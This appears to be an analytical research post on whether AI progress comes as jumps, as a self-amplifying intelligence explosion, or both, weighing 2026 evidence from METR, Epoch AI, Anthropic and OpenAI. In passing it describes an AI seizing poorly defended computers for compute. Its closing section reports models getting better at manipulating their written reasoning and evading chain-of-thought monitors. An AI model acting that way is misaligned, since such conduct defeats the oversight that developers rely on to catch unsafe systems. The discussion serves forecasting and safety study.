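In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord notes that capability can grow without limit only if the growth function f(A), the speed of progress at capability A, stays above zero at every level the AI must pass through. If f(A) falls to zero at any of those levels, the feedback loop stops there, even if it would be strong at higher levels.

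Suppose the explosion-only law from the earlier example, dA/dt = 0.693·A^1.5 with HLMI at A = 1, holds except between A = 4 and A = 8, where f(A) is zero, perhaps because the next improvement needs an idea that AI at that level can't find. Capability reaches 4 after 1.44 years and stays there. If a new method then raises it by half, to 6, the loop stays stalled. If the method triples it, to 12, the loop restarts and capability reaches its vertical asymptote ten months later. The jump to 12 doesn't change the growth law, but it carries AI past the stalled range.

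A jump is necessary here only if human research is also stuck. If people could still double capability every year without AI, they would get from 4 to 8 in a year, and the loop would restart without a jump.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, described an extremely slow self-improvement loop. An AI running on a thousand processors calculates that it will need fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind. It then gains far more computing power by taking over poorly defended computers or renting them. Yudkowsky suggested that 10,000 times as much computing power might make the AI only ten times faster at improving itself, but that would still cut the fifty years to five.

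Yudkowsky also argued that the extra hardware could turn a weak loop into a self-sustaining one, because each later improvement to the software would run on many more machines and so lead to more improvements. This part of the argument is less secure, because in the equation dA/dt = kA^p, a one-off increase in hardware raises k but not the exponent p. Burtsev's basic model likewise separates the speed of progress from the strength of the loop. Yudkowsky's conclusion needs a further assumption, such as that the larger system can make kinds of improvement that the smaller one could not.

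A new idea can change the strength of the loop more directly. In one version of Burtsev's model, current methods have a limit, X, and progress becomes harder as capability, x, approaches it. The reproduction number is then

g(X − x)/β

where g is how strongly a gain in capability raises later research productivity, and β sets how sharply progress gets harder near the limit. Burtsev uses X = 1 and β = 2. If g is 3, the reproduction number starts at 1.5 and falls below 1 once capability is a third of the way to the limit. At x = 0.5 it is 0.75, and the loop is dying out. If a breakthrough then doubles the limit to 2, the reproduction number rises to 2.25 and the loop becomes self-amplifying again.

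A jump that uses up room for improvement has the opposite effect. If an unusually large training run with existing methods takes capability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reproduction number falls from 1.2 to 0.75, which ends the self-amplifying phase. So whether a jump makes an explosion more likely depends on what caused the jump.

An explosion can also begin without any jump. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes Enrico Fermi's first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, which his team built up in layers. The 57th layer made the reaction self-sustaining, though it was much like the 56th. At a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, so it rose 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes that Fermi let the reactor run. An ordinary improvement in AI could similarly start an explosion if the feedback loop was already close to the threshold. The more likely this is, the less the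 probability of an explosion depends on a jump.

### How feedback makes ordinary progress look sudden

If AI starts to speed up AI research before HLMI, later breakthroughs come closer together. Suppose each breakthrough doubles capability and would take human researchers a year. If AI has made research twelve times faster, three breakthroughs take three months and raise capability eightfold.

By AI Impacts' measure, the three months contain three years of progress, or 2.75 years more than expected. But each breakthrough took the usual amount of research, so a graph of capability against research effort would show no jump. Under MTAIR's definitions, the extra progress counts as part of the feedback loop because AI caused it.

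The definitions are harder to apply when AI finds a missing gear. Suppose AI takes a month to find one that people would have taken a year to find. The gear explains why capability rises so much at once, and the feedback loop explains why it rises eleven months early. A reasonable rule is to ask whether capability would have risen just as abruptly if people had made the discovery. If so, the rise is a discontinuity, and the feedback loop only made it happen sooner.

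Feedback can also magnify differences too small to count as jumps. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to amplify even small irregularities in progress. Suppose two developers both follow the explosion-only law, and one starts with AI that is 10% more capable. The lead would stay at 10% if capability doubled every year, but under this law the leader's AI is 13 times as capable as its rival's after 2.7 years. The rival may think the leader has made a sudden breakthrough, although both curves are smooth.

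### Model generations and late releases

Because AI models are released one at a time, even steady progress reaches users in steps. If capability doubles every year and a new model appears every six months, each model is 41% more capable than the last, and six months of progress becomes available in a single day. To tell whether a model is a real jump, forecasters have to compare it with the trend across earlier models, not just with the previous model.

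A strengthening feedback loop makes these steps larger. The table shows what the public would see if capability inside a laboratory followed the explosion-only law and the laboratory released its latest system every six months.

| Years after HLMI | Capability | Compared with the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.6 times |
| 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 10.6 | 2.4 times |
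| 2.5 | 56 | 5.3 times |

The last step is more than fivefold, but it has no separate cause. Ord warns that larger gains per release could prevent society from learning from the harm done by AI of intermediate strength. This danger is the same whether a jump or a feedback loop causes the larger gains.

The feedback loop may also run in steps inside the laboratory, and the generation time then affects how large they are.

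A developer can also produce a large step by training a much bigger model than usual. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that this may partly explain why the model was above the earlier trend in 2026, in which case later models could return to a slower pace.

#### What outsiders don't see

Delay alone can't put a model above the old trend. Suppose a laboratory's AI doubles in capability every year, but the laboratory releases nothing for two years. Its next public model will be four times as capable as its last. This may look like a jump after a long plateau, but the model is still on the old trend.

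If the same laboratory had been on the explosion-only path since HLMI, its next public model would be 10.6 times as capable. Outsiders would see a rise well above the trend and might conclude that there had been a discontinuity, but the laboratory's staff would have seen capability rise smoothly for two years. MTAIR's definition concerns the capabilities of AI rather than of products on sale, so by that definition there would have been no discontinuity.

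*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a scenario in which leading companies "go quiet", keeping their own discoveries secret while still benefiting from public research. The leader starts a year ahead, and leaks and spying cut its lead to six months. But by then progress is so fast that six months is like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. In this scenario, secrecy and a strong feedback loop produce the large lead without any jump in progress.

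A commenter on the post gave a practical reason to expect developers to use AI on their own research first. The programmers already know the field and can start without designing or marketing a product. Laboratories already treat internal use as a separate stage. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an alignment assessment done before internal deployment.

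### Explosions that begin before HLMI

Although MTAIR's definition starts an explosion at HLMI, Burtsev argues that the feedback loop can become self-amplifying at any level of capability.

The loop could even become self-amplifying without a better model. Burtsev's full formula for the reproduction number includes *operational closure*, the share of AI's potential contribution to research that survives testing, review and integration and so improves later systems. Suppose the reproduction number would be 2 if none of this contribution were lost. If only 40% gets through, the number is 0.8 and the loop dies out. If the laboratory improves its testing and review so that 70% gets through, the number rises to 1.4 and the loop becomes self-amplifying, although the AI is no more capable than before and people still do part of the work.

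A loop of AI improving AI might drive AI from well below HLMI to far above it within weeks. This wouldn't count as a discontinuity, because the loop caused the rise. On a literal reading of the definition, the part of the rise before HLMI wouldn't belong to an intelligence explosion either, because the AI doing the research wasn't yet HLMI. If the loop stopped producing gains soon after HLMI arrived, the whole episode would count as neither a discontinuity nor an intelligence explosion.

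Martin and Eth clearly didn't intend this. The simplest fix is to allow AI of any level to start an intelligence explosion and to use HLMI only as a reference point on the capability scale.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as scoring well on tests of AI research, from broad ones that matter throughout the economy. An early feedback loop could accelerate the narrow capabilities while AI remained poor at much other work. If the loop then led to a method for learning other jobs quickly, HLMI might seem to arrive suddenly after a long acceleration that few people outside the field had noticed. The same progress would look like an explosion on a graph of narrow capabilities but might look more like a jump on a graph of broad ones.

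### Does the two-by-two grid survive?

The grid is still useful for separating causes. A missing component and a self-amplifying loop are different explanations for a rise in capability, even when one triggers the other or both contribute to the same rise. The grid is less useful for describing what will happen, because each of its four cells covers very different possible histories. Martin and Eth say their four graphs are not exhaustive, since the only jumps they show pass through HLMI.

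The timing of the jump can make a large difference among histories that count as "both", even when the size of the jump and the feedback loop are the same. If we add a 16-fold jump to the explosion-only law at HLMI, the asymptote comes 0.72 years after HLMI. If the jump comes one year later, the asymptote comes 1.47 years after HLMI, and if it comes two years later, 2.22 years.

A finer scheme would replace the two yes-or-no answers with estimates of:

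- the size of the largest step that feedback did not cause, in years of progress at the earlier rate;
- the strength of the feedback, and the range of capability over which it remains self-amplifying;
- when the step and the self-amplifying phase occur, relative to HLMI and to each other.

Bostrom's crossover, when AI begins to supply most of the effort to improve itself, would be another useful reference point for timing. Partial automation can start the self-improvement loop early, so crossover may come well before HLMI. A jump in AI's research ability speeds up progress more if it comes after crossover, because AI is then the main contributor.

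These estimates would also show when forecasters disagree only about cut-offs. One forecaster might call any step worth more than two years of progress a jump, while another might require ten. They could expect exactly the same future and still put it in different cells. Anyone with the finer estimates can reconstruct the grid by choosing cut-offs, but not the other way round.

The drawback is that forecasters would have to estimate several uncertain quantities and how they depend on each other. The grid is enough for many purposes if forecasters state their cut-offs and directly give a probability for each of the four cells.

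## Can measurements tell a jump from a feedback loop?

How far ahead of trend AI appears to be depends on the scale. Suppose the best AI systems of five successive years score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 on a test. Scores had been rising by 10 points a year, so the last gain of 20 points equals two years of progress and puts AI one year ahead of trend. A researcher who thinks every 10 points doubles what AI can do might report 2^(score/10) instead.

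| Year | Test score | 2^(score/10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | 8 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 |
| 5 | 60 | 64 |

On the new scale, a straight line through the values for years 3 and 4 rises by 8 a year. At that rate, the next gain of 48 should take six years. It took one, so the same event now puts AI five years ahead of trend. An exponential curve fitted to the right-hand column would again put AI one year ahead, because doubling every year predicts 32 for year 5 and 64 for year 6. A claim that AI is ahead of trend therefore depends on both the scale and the type of curve.

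AI has no natural scale that would settle which measure to use. The forum commenter dprkay points out in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that a steady rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of task that AI can complete. The same progress is therefore a straight line on one measure and a steepening curve on the other. Tests can also miss practical effects. In Martin and Eth's example, a small gain in accuracy makes a language model able to run a company.

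Tests can also overstate progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that forecasters infer from benchmark scores with those that AI companies observe in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A constant ratio would shift the trend line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Part of the gap may come from what counts as success. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that the maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard coding test.

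### What survives a change of scale

Toby Ord showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a vertical asymptote remains after rescaling, whereas "super-exponential" growth may not. In the earlier example, capability starts at 10 and squares every year. Its logarithms are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth, and taking logarithms again gives a straight line. But if capability goes to infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too. The exception is a scale with a ceiling, such as a test score, which can't exceed 100% even if capability is infinite.

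This doesn't help much in practice, because no finite set of measurements can show whether a curve has an asymptote.

Sudden changes are more useful because they appear on any smooth scale. A step remains a step, though its size in points will differ. Likewise, if progress suddenly doubles in speed on one smooth scale, it doubles in speed on all of them. If y is the original score and g(y) is the rescaled one, the slope of the rescaled score is g′(y)·dy/dt. The score y is the same immediately before and after the change, so g′(y) cancels when we divide the slope after the change by the slope before it.

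The cancellation works only close to the date of the change. When researchers compare average speeds over a year or more on either side, the ratio depends on the scale again. An intelligence explosion looks like gradual steepening in its early stages, and gradual steepening is the least secure finding because a straight line on one scale can curve upwards on another.

### Three signatures

With a fixed scale, the explanations predict different shapes. A jump shifts the line up, while an explosion makes it steeper and steeper. An outside speed-up, such as a lasting rise in the growth of spending, makes the line steeper only once.

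Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. The table shows how many points it gains after some event under each explanation. The sizes are arbitrary, except that they make all three curves meet after eight months.

| Months after the event | Jump of 10 points, then the old pace | Pace doubles once | Pace keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
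| 12 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 18 | 32.5 | 45 | 73 |

In the last column, the pace rises from 15 points a year to 60 within the first year. Even so, an observer who tested a new model every four months, with an error of a few points each time, would have trouble telling the second explanation from the third before the end of that year. The difference would be obvious by 18 months.

A temporary speed-up looks like a change of slope while it lasts and leaves a change of level afterwards. If progress runs at twice its usual speed for a year and then returns to normal, the line ends up where a sudden jump of one year's normal progress would have put it. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a temporary speed-up. It estimated that the length of task AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, doubling in under four months, compared with threefold a year before 2024, doubling in more than seven. It expected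 slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so much faster than everything else.

A curve can also steepen without a feedback loop. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early figures for 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and the total accelerated because Anthropic made up more and more of it.

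For example, suppose one company starts with 90 units of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. Combined revenue can never grow more than tenfold a year, so the acceleration eventually fades. Progress at the AI frontier can speed up in the same way when a faster laboratory overtakes a slower one.

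### Reasoning models in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most systematic attempt to tell such shapes apart. It tests eight kinds of curve: a single straight line, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, a line with at most one break, and five curves that accelerate to different degrees. The fastest is a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote. (Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in many written steps before they answer.)

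A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data, measured its error over the next six months, then added another data point and repeated this. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster when it isn't.

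They used four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time;
- an index combining several mathematics tests;
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

On the first three, separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off step up and a trend two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real break.

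So 2024 brought both a shift in level and a change in slope. These are poor evidence of a feedback loop, because people developed the new training methods while AI agents were still weak. Epoch AI also points out that several changes happened within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer, so the word "reasoning" covers more than one possible cause.

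The result doesn't rule out an explosion already under way. On any single measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. The three measures that sped up also give a lot of weight to programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. All three may reflect the same improvement in the same kinds of task, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

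### Anthropic in 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closer to looking for the feedback loop itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, and its team spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

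Their main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

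METR suggested two reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The AI Futures Project's new forecasts use this figure.

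The share is much harder to check than the slope. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can see that METR's staff were convinced, but they can't tell why.

A doubled pace could come from a one-time change in slope or from a slope that is still steepening, because 1.9 is an average. A pace that rose evenly from 1.4 times the old rate in October 2025 to 2.4 times a year later would also average 1.9. dprkay suspects something like this, with a pace of about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and about 2 times only recently.

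#### A step at Mythos Preview

*Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026, was about six months ahead of the earlier trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, because they are well above the trend that a single jump would produce. Adding them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

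dprkay redrew METR's chart, with Claude doing the plotting, to see which other stories would fit. A step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research before the slope changed gave 1.69. On this reading there was a jump *and* a speed-up, and METR's single steeper line mixes the two, which makes the speed-up look larger than it was.

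The fit is plausible but fragile, because it has more adjustable parts than METR's line and relies on few models, whose scores have large errors. dprkay lists several other complications. Smaller models may be catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs. Anthropic has been hiring, which two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report named as a leading factor. Benchmarks may produce straight lines by themselves, because their designers keep making new tests to suit the latest models.

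#### A late arrival of the 2024 speed-up

According to a late 2026 entry in nostalgebraist's Shortform (begun in 2024), progress at the overall frontier sped up about twofold in 2024, but almost all of this came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, again about twofold, and Anthropic then took over the frontier. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, so Anthropic's may have had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

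This is like the revenue example, with laboratories in place of companies' sales. The late-arrival reading fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a part in late 2025, but it fits less well with METR's view that AI is now the main cause. If the reading is right, Anthropic's pace should hold steady or fall back as the method matures, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should keep it rising.

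#### More computing power for research

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. That leaves the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments as well. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

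(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If both inputs triple, progress triples too, but tripling labour alone would multiply it by only 1.8. Labour alone therefore accounts for 0.8 of the total gain of 2, or about 40%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is less than half.

Whether the extra computing power counts as part of the feedback loop depends partly on how the loop is defined. If Anthropic bought it because AI had made researchers more productive, AI is still an indirect cause. But this loop depends on money and chips, so it can't run faster than the company can obtain them.

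#### Feedback

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the strongest case for feedback, though she works at METR without having taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted report. Her argument starts from how much AI must be helping if it has doubled the pace of progress:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If software supplied between half and two-thirds of it and compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
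2. Software progress depends on both research labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the required help is larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but such reports from workers have tended to be too high. The second step is also sensitive to Tadepalli's point. If computing power for experiments had grown in line with labour, a two- to threefold rise in each would be enough.

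Because ideas get harder to find, AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold progress at a constant, faster pace. A straight line that is twice as steep as before can therefore hide a feedback loop that is growing stronger, because diminishing returns cancel the growth. Anyone who waits for the line to curve will miss this kind of loop, which could become an explosion if AI's help began to grow faster than the difficulty of the work.

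Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold with the same two parts, a shape and a cause. By Cotra's account, overall progress must be twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and automation of research must be a plausible reason. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, while Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with both views. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

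Evidence from OpenAI casts doubt on the claim that AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic. Grendel1209 (2026) reasons in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if it had, OpenAI should show a large effect too, since its models are not far behind. OpenAI's published figures show that researchers' use of AI grew about tenfold between July and November 2026, and code written per person rose steeply, perhaps eightfold. But the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off.

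More code doesn't reliably indicate more research output. Anthropic's staff had also reported an eightfold rise in code, and METR's Thomas Kwa inferred from it only that AI had plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive. The flat number of experiments is stronger evidence against a feedback loop, but it doesn't rule one out. Researchers may be short of computing power and using AI to choose or design better experiments instead of running more. Sherburn found that leading models were better at this than the best human expert.

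### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Pretraining loss* measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly as a basis for shared safety limits. He regards pretraining loss as the key to following AI progress.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it assigns to the actual next word, "chocolate". Do the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

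loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N correct tokens. A lower loss means better prediction. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives a typical probability for the correct token. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of OpenAI's values, and the right-hand column converts them.

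| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and a third colleague at METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by a fixed percentage with each tenfold increase in computing power. If computing power grows at a constant rate, loss should therefore fall by less each year. This makes a sudden steepening more surprising on this scale than on an index that normally follows a straight line.

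The factor of seven depends a good deal on how slow the preceding years were. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which would take more than three and a half years at a rate of 0.022 a year. The earlier trend line therefore averages one early drop with a long stretch of little change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5, which is older and larger than GPT-5.5, did about as well, so part of the fall in 2026 only regained a level that OpenAI had already reached.

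Averaged over the whole period since GPT-4, the change looks much slower. A drop from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 by about September 2026 is a little over 0.04 a year.

#### Two years of research at once?

In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) considers this the leading explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the date of the break. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas accumulated in the meantime, and then used its idle computing power in a few successively larger training runs. The largest runs usually take three or four months, so there was time for these steps between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

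This is a backlog, which shifts the level gradually over several models. It would look like a jump to someone who had followed only the loss, but it wouldn't need any contribution from AI. If gw is right, the fall should slow once the backlog runs out, which could happen within one or two more generations of models.

gw's explanation accounts for the timing well, and it relies on facts that were public before anyone saw the graph. It doesn't exclude feedback, because AI may have helped OpenAI's staff solve the pretraining problems or carry out two years' worth of ideas in a few months. Pachocki expects that AI could bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that he sees the main effect of AI on pretraining as still to come.

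#### Could the break be an artefact?

OpenAI measured loss on code from its own software and acknowledges that the sample is small. Ord worries that the shape of the graph may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may have distorted the trend. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for it. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10% fewer, longer tokens. A model that predicts the code as a whole equally well would then have an 11% higher loss per token, so a true 0.91 would appear as 1.01. An uncorrected change could therefore have made progress between GPT-4 and 2026 look slower than it was. It couldn't explain the fall since February unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

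The choice of test text may also matter. If OpenAI put more code into its training data, loss on code would fall even if the models became no better at other things. Raschka mentions the proportion of code as an example of the unglamorous work behind better pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared small models on benchmarks instead of loss because the models had learned from different collections of text. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. A large drop in loss could therefore come from new data without any advance in the learning method.

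### Why loss and capability indices disagree

A sevenfold change in one measure can be consistent with a 1.4- to 1.9-fold change in another, because the two measures cover different parts of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that 22-point difference came from reinforcement learning.

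The step that Epoch AI found in 2024 would thus barely show up in OpenAI's loss, and a pretraining surge in 2026 would be diluted in a capability index. If pretraining supplied a tenth of an index's growth before 2026 and later stages of training supplied the rest, a sevenfold speedup in pretraining alone would make the index rise 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 times as fast as before. A large acceleration in one part of training can therefore coexist with a moderate one in the whole. The tenth is only an assumption, and a fall in loss may not translate into index points at a constant rate.

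So neither measure is sufficient alone. A forecaster who relied on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 and might now overestimate the acceleration. An index captures both kinds of progress but can't show whether a gain came from one stage or several. Indices also depend on tests that become less useful over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

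Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Loss falls over time at both companies, but the values can't be compared directly because the tokenizers and test texts differ. Kaplan's comments on computing power are more informative here. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capability in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. According to Kaplan, outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

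This weakens one explanation for Mythos Preview, that Anthropic had trained a model with far more computing power than usual, to the extent that the explanation relied on such estimates. It also means that gw's account of OpenAI and its idle computing power may not apply to Anthropic. Ruling out a burst of training compute doesn't establish a feedback loop, because better algorithms could still come from people, AI or both.

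### Which data would decide?

More points on the same graphs would help identify the shape, but other kinds of data are needed to identify the cause. The explanations predict different results for both the additional points and the other data.

| Evidence | Jump or backlog | Outside speed-up | Strengthening feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index through 2027 | Returns to the old pace | Keeps the new pace | Keeps getting steeper, unless returns diminish as fast |
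| Loss at a fixed amount of training compute | Drops over a few models, then slows | Falls at a steady rate | Falls further with each generation |
| Output of research teams given an older AI model | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Drops clearly |
| Growth in staff, data and computing power for research | No unusual growth needed | Explains the faster pace | Too slow to explain the faster pace |

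The second row addresses Raschka's wish to see OpenAI's loss plotted against training compute instead of the date. Such a graph would separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. It would be more convincing with one tokenizer, several kinds of test text and enough detail about the training data to tell whether the models had simply seen more code.

The randomised trial in the third row, which Cunningham and colleagues' model requires, is the most direct test of AI's contribution. It needs to run for months because a team with a worse assistant may keep up for a while using ideas it already has. Without a trial, companies could publish monthly figures for the inputs in the fourth row, along with the dates staff began using each internal model. If progress repeatedly sped up a few months after a better assistant arrived, and not after increases in hiring or computing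 power, that would be good evidence for feedback.

dprkay guesses that an improvement in algorithms takes three to six months longer to show up through pretraining than through the later stages of training. Models that researchers began using in autumn 2026 may therefore not affect the loss of new models until well into 2027, so a flat stretch in the graphs before then would be weak evidence against a feedback loop.

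## What does each combination change for warning, power and growth?

### Warning and safety work

Safety researchers mostly study existing AI, so their results are useful only if the next systems are similar enough and there is time to apply those results. *takes on takeoff*, a forum post by leogao, lists reasons to care about discontinuities. The first reason in the table accounts for most of leogao's concern. The right-hand column shows whether each reason also applies to a fast but smooth intelligence explosion.

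| Reason to care about a jump | Does it apply to a fast, smooth explosion? |
|---|---|
| Safety methods that worked before may fail afterwards | Partly, because they may fail on intermediate systems first |
| Earlier research may not transfer, and may give a false sense of security | Partly, for the same reason |
| There may be little or no time between a warning shot and catastrophe | Yes, in the late stages |
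| It is harder to coordinate and slow down | Yes |
| It is harder to tell when the danger is close | Less, because doubling times visibly shorten |
| Methods that use AI to supervise slightly smarter AI need small steps | Only if developers have no time to check each step |

The four example trajectories show how the two problems differ. Suppose developers take three months to test a system and fix the faults they find. For each trajectory, the next table shows how many times more capable their newest system is at the end of that period than the system they tested.

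| Years after HLMI | Neither | Jump only | Explosion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (just after any jump) | 1.2 | 19 | 1.2 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 | – |
| 2.75 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 8.1 | – |

In the jump-only world, the gap is dangerous only once, right after the jump. If the new system does no lasting harm, researchers have a year to study each further doubling. In the explosion-only world, the gap stays below 1.7 for two years, but three weeks after the table's last row it reaches 19, as large as the gap after the jump. By then the developers have been able to test many intermediate systems. With both a jump and an explosion, they have no such systems to test and only a few months after the jump to catch up.

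Safety methods can also stop working without a jump. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes this happening to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which OpenAI reads a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's tests show that the method is becoming less reliable. Newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and they are better at manipulating what they write. OpenAI noticed the decline in time to look for additional methods, such as monitors that read activity inside the neural network. After a jump, developers might discover the same weakness only when the new system exploited it.

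Pachocki adds that progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to progress in AI. For instance, advances in reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. A jump could therefore skip the systems researchers would have used to invent a safety method, as well as those they would have tested it on.

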